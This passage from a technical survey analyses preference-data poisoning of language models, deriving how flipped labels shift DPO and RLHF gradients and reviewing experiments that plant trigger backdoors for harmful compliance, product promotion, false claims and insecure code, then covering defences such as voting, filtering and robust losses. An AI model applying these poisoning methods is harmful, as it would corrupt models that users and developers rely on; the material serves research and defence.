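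Suppose the poisoned reward model overvalues responses that recommend a certain product by 2 points, and the chatbot recommends it in 1% of its responses. By the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of a recommendation by $e^{2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of responses with a recommendation rises to 36%, and with $\beta = 2$ to only 2.7%. Reaching the best policy may take a long time because training starts with few recommendations to reinforce. The same problem delayed the backdoor in Lai and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. If the chatbot never produces a recommendation during training, the false reward has no effect on it. But if the flipped pairs have trained the reward model to overvalue recommendations of the product in general, the chatbot can learn to make them on prompts that no annotator saw.

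In DPO, the flipped pair acts on the chatbot at once. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

so each update raises the probability of whichever response has the "better" label and lowers that of the other. This happens even if the chatbot would never have written either of them. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks the opposite way from the label. On honest data that helps the model correct its mistakes, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it. On poisoned data it gives the most weight to flips of comparisons that the model had right.

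### The constant gradient shift

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), this effect takes a very simple form for log-linear policies:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y')}}.$$

The features $\psi(x,y)$ are a fixed list of numbers that describes a prompt and a response, scaled so that its length is at most 1. Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the two responses' features. The denominators cancel in $z$, which leaves

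$$z = \beta\,(\theta^\top v - b), \qquad b = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)-1$, and the gradient of $z$ is $\beta v$. The clean pair therefore has the gradient

$$g_{\text{clean}} = \beta\,(\sigma(z)-1)\,v.$$

Swapping the responses turns the loss into $-\log\sigma(-z)$, whose gradient is

$$g_{\text{flipped}} = \beta\,\sigma(z)\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_{\text{flipped}} - g_{\text{clean}} = \beta v.$$

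Flipping a comparison adds the same vector to the gradient throughout training, because that vector does not depend on the model's parameters.

At $z = 2$, $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.88. If we leave out the common factor $\beta v$, the clean pair pulls the model towards the better response with a weight of 0.12, and the flipped pair pulls it the other way with a weight of 0.88, about seven times as hard. The ratio of the flipped pair's weight to the clean pair's is always $e^z$, so the weights are equal at $z=0$, and the flipped pair's is about 150 times as large at $z=5$.

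One flip outweighs seven honest pairs only at first, because the honest pairs pull harder as the flips lower $z$. If many pairs have the same $v$ and an attacker flips a share $f$ of them, the pulls balance at $\sigma(z) = 1-f$. Flipping 12% holds $z$ at 2, and the model's preference reverses only when $f$ exceeds one half. As with Kearns and Li's rare input, the attacker does best where few honest pairs have a similar $v$.

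The same identity holds for logistic regression. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) show that DPO with a log-linear policy and RLHF with a linear reward model both reduce to logistic regression on feature differences. In the linear reward model, a flip adds $v$ to the gradient, but this changes the reward parameters, and the effect on the chatbot still depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

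### Choosing the flips before training

Because $\beta v$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, an attacker who knows the features can compute the effect of every possible flip on the gradient before training begins. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the parameters $\theta^\dagger$, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the total clean loss there. The attacker needs a set $F$ of pairs to flip such that

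$$g^\dagger + \sum_{i\in F}\beta v_i = 0.$$

Yang and colleagues add a small penalty to the loss so that it has only one minimum, which guarantees that training ends at $\theta^\dagger$. Gradient cancelling uses the same condition, but here the attacker can't design the examples and can only choose among the flips possible in the dataset. An exact solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard in general.

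A greedy method is often good enough. It picks the flip whose effect best matches the direction of the remaining gap, subtracts that effect and repeats. In one test on 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the researchers chose a target they knew seven flips could reach, and the method found exactly those seven in well under a millisecond.

The same calculation shows when an attack is impossible. A feature difference has a length of at most 2, so one flip changes the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. Shifts in different directions add up to less than shifts in the same direction, so the same number of flips can move the gradient less in a dataset of varied comparisons than in one where many pairs differ in the same respect.

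Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, look for the cheapest flips that produce a given reward model. Many sets of flips have exactly the same effect, because only the sum of their shifts matters. If three pairs have feature differences $v$, $v$ and $2v$, flipping the third does as much as flipping the first two. In general, let $\Phi$ be the matrix with the feature differences as its columns, and let the vector $u$ list the change to each label. Any other change $u'$ with

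$$\Phi u' = \Phi u$$

leads to the same reward model if its features stay fixed. An attacker can therefore take any planned attack and replace it with the cheapest equivalent one. With far more pairs than features, there are many equivalents to choose from, and the savings tend to be larger.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that the total change to the labels must be at least

$$\frac{\|Pu\|_2^2}{\|Pu\|_\infty},$$

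where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the rows of $\Phi$, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest entry in absolute value. In the example, $Pu = (\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, and the bound is one flip, which is what flipping the third pair costs. The theory lets the attacker change a label by a fraction. That is realistic only when many annotators label the same pair, so a real attack may cost more or miss its target slightly.

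A defender can also calculate the length of a shift, $\beta\|v\|$, without knowing which labels are wrong, because it is the same whichever response the label favours. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this length to choose which pairs to trim.

### Where real language models differ

A log-linear policy resembles a network in which only the last layer is trainable. Developers normally train many layers of a language model, so its features change during training. A flip then adds

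$$\beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

to the gradient. This is still exact, but it now depends on $\theta$. An attacker can compute it at the target parameters, at the cost of backpropagating through the network for every pair, and choose flips that make the total gradient zero there. Yang and colleagues point out that this no longer guarantees success. The loss of a neural network can have many points with zero gradient, and training may end at a different one. A small remaining gradient at the target doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be close to it either.

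The calculation is therefore most reliable when fine-tuning barely changes the features. Feature-collision attacks on image classifiers also relied on fixed features, and they became much weaker when the victim retrained every layer. Flipped preference labels might lose less of their effect, because they still train the model towards the wrong preference after the features have changed, whereas feature-collision images are correctly labelled.

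### How many pairs it takes to impose a policy

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many pairs an attacker must add to make the trained model follow a chosen target policy. Their attacker is much more powerful than an annotator. It knows the clean data, the reference policy and the training method. It can add complete pairs or write the whole dataset, and it can find two responses with any feature difference it wants. They leave label flips to future work.

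The DPO loss in this analysis includes a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ for moving away from the reference policy's parameters. Let $D = \|\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|$ be the distance to the target. At the target, the penalty pulls the model back, and the training pairs have to counteract it. Measured by its inner product with $\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the penalty's pull is $\lambda D^2$, while a single pair can contribute at most

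$$\max_z \frac{z}{1+e^z} \approx 0.28,$$

the same limit as in Lu and colleagues' budget for logistic regression. Holding the model exactly at the target therefore takes at least $\lambda D^2/0.28$ pairs. If there are $\bar n$ clean pairs and the attacker only has to get within a distance $t$ of the target, the number of added pairs satisfies

$$n_{\text{DPO}} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,(D - t)^2 - \bar n.$$

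With $\lambda = 1$, $t = 0$ and no clean data, a target at distance 10 takes about 360 pairs, and one at distance 20 takes about 1,440. The bound subtracts $\bar n$ because the clean pairs might all pull towards the target. With 10,000 clean pairs, the bound gives no information about targets closer than about 53.

For RLHF, Nika and colleagues prove an upper bound. Let $\omega^\dagger$ be the parameters of a linear reward for which the target policy is the best one. When each prompt gets a single response, some attack succeeds with

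$$n_{\text{RLHF}} \;\le\; \left\lceil\frac{1}{0.28}\big(\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|\big)\right\rceil.$$

Dividing the first bound by the second gives the minimum ratio of pairs the attacker needs against DPO to pairs needed against RLHF. The researchers conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF does, and that this difference grows as the target gets farther from the reference policy.

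This advantage depends heavily on the penalty. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, then $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. Without clean data, and with $t = 0$, the two bounds differ by a factor of $1/\beta^2$ at any distance, apart from rounding, which is a factor of 100 at $\beta = 0.1$. They differ because the same $\lambda$ restrains the policy's parameters much more than the reward model's. With clean data, the ratio of the bounds starts below zero and rises towards $1/\beta^2$ as the target moves away. The original DPO loss has no such penalty, and with $\lambda = 0$ the DPO bound is never positive.

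Other work is less favourable to DPO. Zhou and colleagues consider an adversary who inspects the dataset and sets the labels of up to a share $\alpha$ of the pairs. If the $n$ pairs cover every direction in feature space, the error in the estimated parameters is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$C\left(\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the rewards and on how well the data cover the weakest direction. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. If coverage is uneven, the guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every policy the model could learn. A cautious version of RLHF, which judges each policy by the worst reward consistent with the data, needs coverage only of the policy it competes with. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes DPO as trading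 robustness for simplicity, and warns that it can badly overfit noisy labels.

These results are compatible because one concerns how much poisoning it takes to force a model towards a distant target, and the other concerns the damage done by a fixed share of wrong labels. They don't show which method is safer in practice, since both analyses use linear models, and ordinary RLHF relies on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy rather than on worst-case rewards.

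### No correct labels to check against

An annotator who flips preference labels has less freedom than most attackers on classifiers, because the prompts and responses are fixed, but the flips are harder to recognise. In a set of animal photographs, a dog labelled "fish" is plainly a mistake. Preference data contain many honest labels that favour the worse response, and the Bradley-Terry model gives such labels a nonzero probability. If 10,000 pairs each have a reward gap of 1, about 2,690 honest labels will favour the worse response, with a standard deviation of 44. An attacker who adds 50 more raises the total by about as much as chance often does, so even a developer who knew every true reward couldn't detect the attack from the total.

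Developers can't look up the true rewards, which are hidden quantities in the model. Asking more people only yields more opinions, and a test set of held-out comparisons has the same limitation. An attacker can exploit this by choosing pairs of responses that are about equally good but differ in some other way. Suppose two equally helpful answers recommend different products. Honest annotators will split roughly evenly, so nobody can call a vote for either answer wrong. But $v$ may still be long, and if the attacker always votes for the same product, the shifts add up. Only the pattern of these votes across many pairs could reveal the attack.

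Filtering out harmful text doesn't solve the problem either, because developers include dangerous requests in preference data so that the model can learn to refuse them. HH-RLHF, one of the datasets in Yang and colleagues' experiments on robust DPO, draws partly on people's deliberate attempts to get harmful answers out of language models. Removing all such text would also remove the examples that teach the model to refuse, which often pair a refusal with a harmful answer. Flipping the label on such a pair marks the harmful answer as preferred without changing the text, so a filter that reads only the prompt and the responses can't distinguish the poisoned pair from the clean one.

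## Experiments with poisoned preference data

### From the reward model to the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a backdoor by marking harmful answers as better than harmless ones when the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger was meant to make a chatbot comply with any harmful request. Their attacker is an annotator who both writes the prompts and chooses between the responses, and so can put the trigger into the data. To simulate this, they added the trigger to some of the prompts in HH-RLHF's 42,537 harmlessness pairs and flipped the labels on those pairs. They then trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

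Poisoning only 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on test prompts with the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5%. Poisoning 5% cut it to 28.2%. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the original annotators preferred. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. The larger model was about as vulnerable.

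The chatbot was much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr trained it using the poisoned reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when they poisoned about 5% of the pairs.

Rando and Tramèr's explanation is that the attacker supplies prompts for this stage but can't write the chatbot's responses or score them. Suppose the chatbot complies with 2% of harmful requests before reinforcement learning begins, and answers each prompt once. It will write about 4 harmful responses to the 212 triggered prompts, so the false rewards will have little to reinforce. At a 5% poisoning rate, it will write about 43. They also suggest that RLHF can handle poisoned labels because it already has to handle disagreement among honest annotators.

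A 3% poisoning rate was enough to implant the backdoor when PPO ran for two epochs instead of one, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. The chatbot saw triggered prompts about 2,550 times at the 3% rate, compared with 2,130 times at 5%, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the rate, because the reward model was also less thoroughly poisoned at 3% (its accuracy with the trigger was 38.2%, compared with 28.2% at 5%). An attack limited to one harmful topic also succeeded at 3%, though it had little effect on other topics.

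Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, without reinforcement learning, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts, even at a 10% poisoning rate. Rando and Tramèr therefore conclude that reinforcement learning makes the backdoor work on new prompts, although it also makes the attack harder.

The 5% figure depends on the researchers' set-up, which used the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. If a developer used fresh prompts for PPO, the trigger would not appear in them and the chatbot would have no chance to learn it. The researchers also assumed that nobody checks the labels, and they took the responses from an existing dataset, whereas a developer would normally collect them from the model being trained.

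### Label flips without a trigger

An annotator who only compares responses cannot add a trigger. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) limited the attacker to flipping labels, but let the attacker see the whole dataset and choose which labels to flip. The attacker's goal was to make the chatbot's answers longer, which costs users more when a company charges by the token.

RankPoison starts with pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response. It keeps the pairs whose two responses get nearly equal scores from a clean reward model, then flips the preference labels on those with the largest difference in length. The flipped pairs therefore consistently favour the longer response but contain little information about safety.

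Wang and colleagues used a method called RankPoison to choose 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to flip, then trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73.1% of prompts, compared with 57.1% when the flips were chosen at random from pairs whose preferred response was shorter. RankPoison increased the average answer from 63 tokens to 86 and the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%. Random flips added less length but raised the harmful share to 13.7%. Without RankPoison's filter, which limits flips to near-ties, answers averaged 116 tokens, but 16.7% were harmful, which a developer would be more likely to notice. At a 1% poisoning rate, RankPoison no longer had a clear advantage over random flips.

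Length is probably an easy target for RLHF, because a chatbot already writes answers of many lengths. A safe chatbot, by contrast, rarely writes the harmful answers that Rando and Tramèr's attack needs.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested a more powerful attacker, who adds whole preference pairs with responses written to present a chosen subject in a good or bad light. The experiment on HH-RLHF added 2,000 such pairs, or 4.6% of the preference data. Poisoned responses also made up 2.3% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, so the chatbot could learn to write them before reinforcement learning began. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites *Best-of-Venom* among attacks that steered a model by poisoning 1% to 5% of the data.

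### DPO at a 0.5% poisoning rate

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried a similar backdoor against DPO. They used the same 42,537 pairs and three models of about 7 billion parameters each. Their attacker trains a model by DPO on the clean data and calculates $z$, the quantity inside the DPO loss, for every pair. The attacker then adds the trigger to the pairs with the highest $z$ and flips their labels.

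For log-linear policies, it is easy to see why this should work. If the reference policy has parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and clean training ends at $\theta_{\text{clean}}$, then

$$z = \beta\,(\theta_{\text{clean}}-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top v.$$

A pair has a high $z$ if its feature difference $v$ is long and points in the direction that honest training moves the model. Flipping that pair pushes the model in nearly the opposite direction.

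The table shows how harmful GPT-4 judged Llama 2's responses to prompts with the trigger, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned pairs | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 4 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.06 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, highest $z$ | 2.09 | 2.61 | 2.96 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.18 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| 4%, highest $z$ | 4.18 | 4.10 | 4.23 | 4.24 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data matched random poisoning at 4%, but only with carefully chosen pairs and five epochs of training. After two epochs it had hardly any effect. The attack also affected Mistral less than Llama 2. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how far the trigger lowered the score that a clean reward model gave to the responses. After five epochs at 0.5%, the drop was 1.62 for Mistral and 2.46 for Llama 2. At 4%, it was 6.22 for Mistral.

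When the poisoned pairs were picked at random, attacks on DPO needed a poisoning rate of about 4% to 5%, much like attacks on PPO in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. DPO was more vulnerable than PPO when the attacker selected the pairs. Rando and Tramèr had also tried poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gaps, which lowered the reward model's accuracy at a 3% rate but did less damage than random selection at 0.5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it against this kind of selection.

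Few annotators could carry out the selective attack, because it requires a model trained on the clean version of the victim's data. Pairs chosen for one model also transfer poorly to others. The top 0.5% of pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, and Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs. Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels even when choosing them by $z$, and had to flip about 50% to get the same effect when choosing them at random. Lowering $\beta$ made the backdoor stronger, as the theory predicts.

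### Twenty-two models

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, compared 22 models with 500 million to 32 billion parameters, training each for one epoch of DPO. In their first attack, they poisoned 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF by adding a trigger to the prompt and having another language model rewrite the preferred response to mention a certain company, politician or political topic. They scored the attack by multiplying the increase in how often the model mentioned the target when the trigger was present by a measure of how little its behaviour changed without it. Averaged over four targets, the scores ranged from 0.67 for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.34 for Qwen-1.5-14B, out of 100.

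The second attack poisoned 5% of another dataset, UltraFeedback, by marking as preferred the response that was worse in one respect, such as honesty or helpfulness. The scores ranged from 13.02 to 33.12. They are not comparable with the first attack's scores because they measure a fall in a reward model's ratings instead of a count of mentions. Helpfulness and instruction-following fell much more than truthfulness and honesty.

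Larger models were not reliably safer. In the first attack, the Qwen-2.5 models scored 7.8 at 500 million parameters, 30.8 at 7 billion, 78.2 at 14 billion and 54.0 at 32 billion. Llama-2's score fell from 65.5 at 7 billion to 11.1 at 13 billion.

The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the choice of model. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama-3-8B with the same company as the target, the rise in mentions ranged from 5 to 97 percentage points. The main comparison used only one trigger, which was among the weakest for this model and company, so a low score in that comparison is poor evidence that a model is safe. The effect can also extend to triggers that are not in the data. Models trained on poisoned prompts with later dates than the clean ones also gave less helpful answers to prompts with even later dates.

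Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate $r$ and the share $m$ of responses that mention the target. For Llama-3-8B and the same company, the fit is

$$\ln m = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. At a rate of 0.1%, mentions would therefore rise only from about 6 in 10,000 responses to 7. This suggests, at least for this target, that Fu and colleagues are wrong to take the formula as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. The formula also can't hold at high rates. For the politician, whose fit was the poorest of the six they report, the equivalent formula predicts mentions in 189% of Llama-3-8B's responses at a 3% rate.

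### Preferences learned but seldom acted on

A model can learn a poisoned preference and still rarely show it. In an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a small DPO experiment in which they trained two models for one epoch on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was a topic. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response expressed a negative opinion about the topic, and the rejected response gave similar information without the opinion.

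After training, Pythia-2.8B gave the negative response the higher probability in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But when the models answered new prompts on the topic, only 30% of Pythia's responses and 7% of Qwen's were negative, up from 1% for each. In the main experiments, supervised fine-tuning on other tasks had given success rates of 82% to 100% at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%.

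Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be DPO's objective, which compares two responses instead of directly making one of them likely. Any particular long response has a tiny probability. Suppose training raises the negative response's probability from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-39}$ and lowers the neutral one's from $10^{-38}$ to $10^{-41}$. The negative response is now 100 times as likely as the neutral one, but the model will almost never write either. Its actual output depends on how far the training generalises to the many responses that appear in no pair.

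The models may instead have memorised which response to prefer in each pair, since the high figures come from pairs they had trained on and the low ones come from new prompts. Testing whether they also prefer negative responses in new pairs would help separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

### Why the reported rates differ

Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison 0.5% of the preference pairs for a noticeable effect, while Wu and colleagues got a weak effect with 10%. Both used DPO, but one difference is the attacker's goal. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacker wanted harmful text, which a pretrained model can usually write already, so the trigger has to cancel the safety training but doesn't have to teach the model anything new. Wu and colleagues' attacker wanted opinions that the starting models almost never expressed unprompted.

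An attack's effect also depends on whether the model has learned to write the attacker's responses before preference training. When Fu and colleagues moved their first attack to the supervised fine-tuning data, the average rise in mentions went from 3.6 to 86.4 percentage points for Phi-2 and from 42.5 to 95.3 for Llama-3-8B. Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, found that supervised fine-tuning alone didn't create a general backdoor. The results may differ because inserting a name is much simpler than complying with harmful requests on every topic, so a model may need fewer examples to learn it.

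Longer training explains some of the gap, since Pathmanathan and colleagues' best result at 0.5% took five epochs and Wu and colleagues trained for one. But longer training doesn't always help the attacker. Fu and colleagues trained Yi-1.5-9B for up to five epochs, and its mentions of two targets rose by less than 10 percentage points.

The studies also measure success differently. An average harmfulness rating of 3.42 could mean that most responses were moderately harmful, or that some were extremely harmful and the rest were refusals. Wu and colleagues count the share of responses that show the behaviour, which is a stricter test than checking whether an average has changed.

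The choice of measure may also help explain conflicting results on PPO. On the same dataset, Dutta and colleagues report successful backdoors at a 1% poisoning rate, far below Rando and Tramèr's 5%. Dutta and colleagues targeted violent requests written in an angry tone, choosing angry phrases that represent a wide range of others so that the backdoor would also work with phrases not used in training. With PPO and 1% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful responses to 65.5% of violent requests with new angry phrases, and Gemma-2B to 57.3%.

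Much of that harm probably wasn't caused by the angry trigger. Dutta and colleagues also poisoned the same models with a fixed trigger unrelated to anger, and those models gave harmful responses to 43.7% and 42.0% of the angry requests. If these figures are a fair baseline, the angry phrases in the training data added about 22 and 15 percentage points. The fixed trigger produced harmful responses about 62% of the time, about 20 points above the same baseline. Rando and Tramèr looked at the rewards of responses to requests on many topics, where an effect of that size might have been hard to see. Their attack also needed less poison when they limited it to one topic. Poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning can't explain the disagreement, because both teams included it.

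Dutta and colleagues' work also allows a fairly direct comparison of DPO and PPO. At a 1% poisoning rate, the success rate on new angry phrases for Gemma-2B was 61.7% with DPO and 57.3% with PPO. At 10%, the rates were 76.0% and 69.2%. DPO was more vulnerable, but by much less than a comparison of 0.5% with 5% would suggest. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards has no preference labels to flip, although Lai and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that clean rewards can still strengthen a backdoor from an earlier stage.

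### Poisoning by vote

Some developers also train on users' votes on a chatbot's answers. A user can choose the prompt and the vote but can't write the answer. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues asked in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026) whether such a user could change what a model states as fact.

Most of their experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses with a positive or negative vote. For a response $y$ with vote $a = \pm 1$, the loss is

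$$1 - \sigma\big(a\beta\,[u - K]\big), \qquad u = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $K$ is the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy on that prompt. If we treat $K$ as a constant and write $q = \sigma(\beta[u-K])$, a positive vote has the gradient

$$-\beta\,q(1-q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Each training step therefore raises the probability of the approved response itself. DPO raises it only relative to another response.

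Hillel and colleagues first tested how much preference training could change a model in principle by letting the attacker put any prompt, response and vote directly into the data. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples, 10% of which supported false claims such as the existence of an invented animal. Afterwards, the model chose the false claim over the true one in 97% of tests and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open questions.

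The unprivileged attacker must first get the model to produce the false claim. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. When asked this way, Zephyr produced the false statement 68% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 47% of the time. Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes in a training set rather than attacking a live service.

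With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the share of tests in which Zephyr chose the false claim about the animal rose from 5% to 51%. It reached 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question the model would later face. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found for other kinds of training. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

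But in those tests the model had to pick one of two statements. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the financial news, the model answered as it had before the attack, even with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. So an ordinary user could make the model favour a false claim presented as an option, but had much more trouble getting it to state one in answer to an open question.

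Insecure code was a more practical target. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace a fact with a new one. Their explanation fits the difference between harmful answers and unfamiliar opinions in the DPO experiments.

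They also repeated the experiment on the invented animal with DPO and call the effects comparable to KTO's, but their figures suggest that DPO was much less vulnerable. The false claim appeared in 11% of the two-choice tests, measured relative to the model before training, and in 5% of the answers to open questions.

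## Filters and robust losses for preference data

Nobody can look up the correct label for a preference pair, so a developer who suspects poisoning can compare the label with other evidence, such as more people's votes or a model's ranking of the responses. Alternatively, the developer can keep every label and choose a loss that limits the harm from wrong ones.

### Extra votes and limits on contributors

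The simplest check is to show each pair to three annotators and keep the majority label. Suppose one of the three is dishonest. If 95% of honest annotators would choose the same response, the dishonest one gets the wrong label accepted only when at least one of the other two makes a mistake, about 10% of the time. On an evenly matched pair, the dishonest annotator succeeds 75% of the time. Majority voting should therefore stop most flips that rank a plainly harmful answer above a harmless one, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack. It would do much less against RankPoison, which targets pairs that are nearly tied.

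A developer can also look for annotators who disagree with their colleagues unusually often, but a cautious attacker can be hard to distinguish from an honest annotator. If every pair has a reward gap of 1, two honest annotators disagree on about 39% of pairs. An attacker who deliberately picks the worse response on a tenth of the pairs disagrees with honest colleagues on about 43%. Over 1,000 shared pairs, about 7 in 500 honest annotators would disagree at least that often by chance.

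Capping each person's contribution means an attacker needs more annotators. With a cap of 100 pairs each, poisoning 5% of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data takes 22 annotators, while poisoning 0.5% takes only three. A cap on users' votes protects less because one person can open many accounts.

For RLHF, a developer can train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues showed in 2023 that such ensembles can keep a chatbot from exploiting the errors of a single reward model. Their protection against poisoning depends on how the developer divides the data. Models trained on the same pairs will probably all learn the same false preference, so their scores won't differ enough to reveal it. If each model is trained on data from different annotators, a few dishonest annotators can corrupt only a few models, and the median score changes little. However,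 each model then has less training data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation.

These estimates come from arithmetic, not experiments.

### Screening by a reward model's features

A reward model's internal activations can show why it prefers one response to another. For *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few of 16,384 features. Many such features correspond to a recognisable theme. The researchers looked for features much more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse, had GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety, and kept 32.

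For each response, let $\Phi$ be the total activation of the features linked to safe behaviour minus the total for unsafe behaviour. A pair's score is

$$\frac{\Phi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Phi(y_l)}{|y_l|},$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. Swapping the label reverses the sign, so flipping the pair with the highest score gives it a very low one. A developer who discards the lowest-scoring pairs should therefore catch many flips from refusals to harmful answers, even if the prompt contains an unknown trigger. The filter would probably miss RankPoison and votes for a particular product, since it ignores features unrelated to safety.

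Shi and colleagues report that discarding the lowest-scoring pairs made newly trained reward models better at judging safety. They removed those pairs from the original datasets, so this tests the filter on existing bad labels, not on labels flipped by an attacker. They also flipped a small number of the highest-scoring pairs, as an attacker might, which made the reward model substantially worse at judging safety but hardly affected its judgement of ordinary chat.

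### Smoothing and correcting the labels

Several variants of DPO allow for wrong labels. Let $L(w,l)$ be the DPO loss on a pair labelled as favouring $w$ over $l$, and $L(l,w)$ the loss with the label swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the assumed flip rate. Ordinary DPO pulls the model towards the labelled preference with a weight of $1-\sigma(z)$, which never reaches zero. In cDPO the weight is $1-\varepsilon-\sigma(z)$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the pull stops once $z$ reaches about 2.2.

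That prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't weaken a flipped pair relative to an honest one. In the earlier example at $z=2$, the honest pair had a weight of 0.12 and the flipped pair 0.88. Smoothing subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.02 and 0.78.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

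The two formulas look similar, but at $\varepsilon=0.1$, cDPO's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, while robust DPO's are 1.125 and $-0.125$. Robust DPO applies Natarajan and colleagues' flip-rate correction to preference pairs, so the effects of random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ cancel out on average.

For a log-linear policy with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs that cover the features well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters is at most of the order of

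$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

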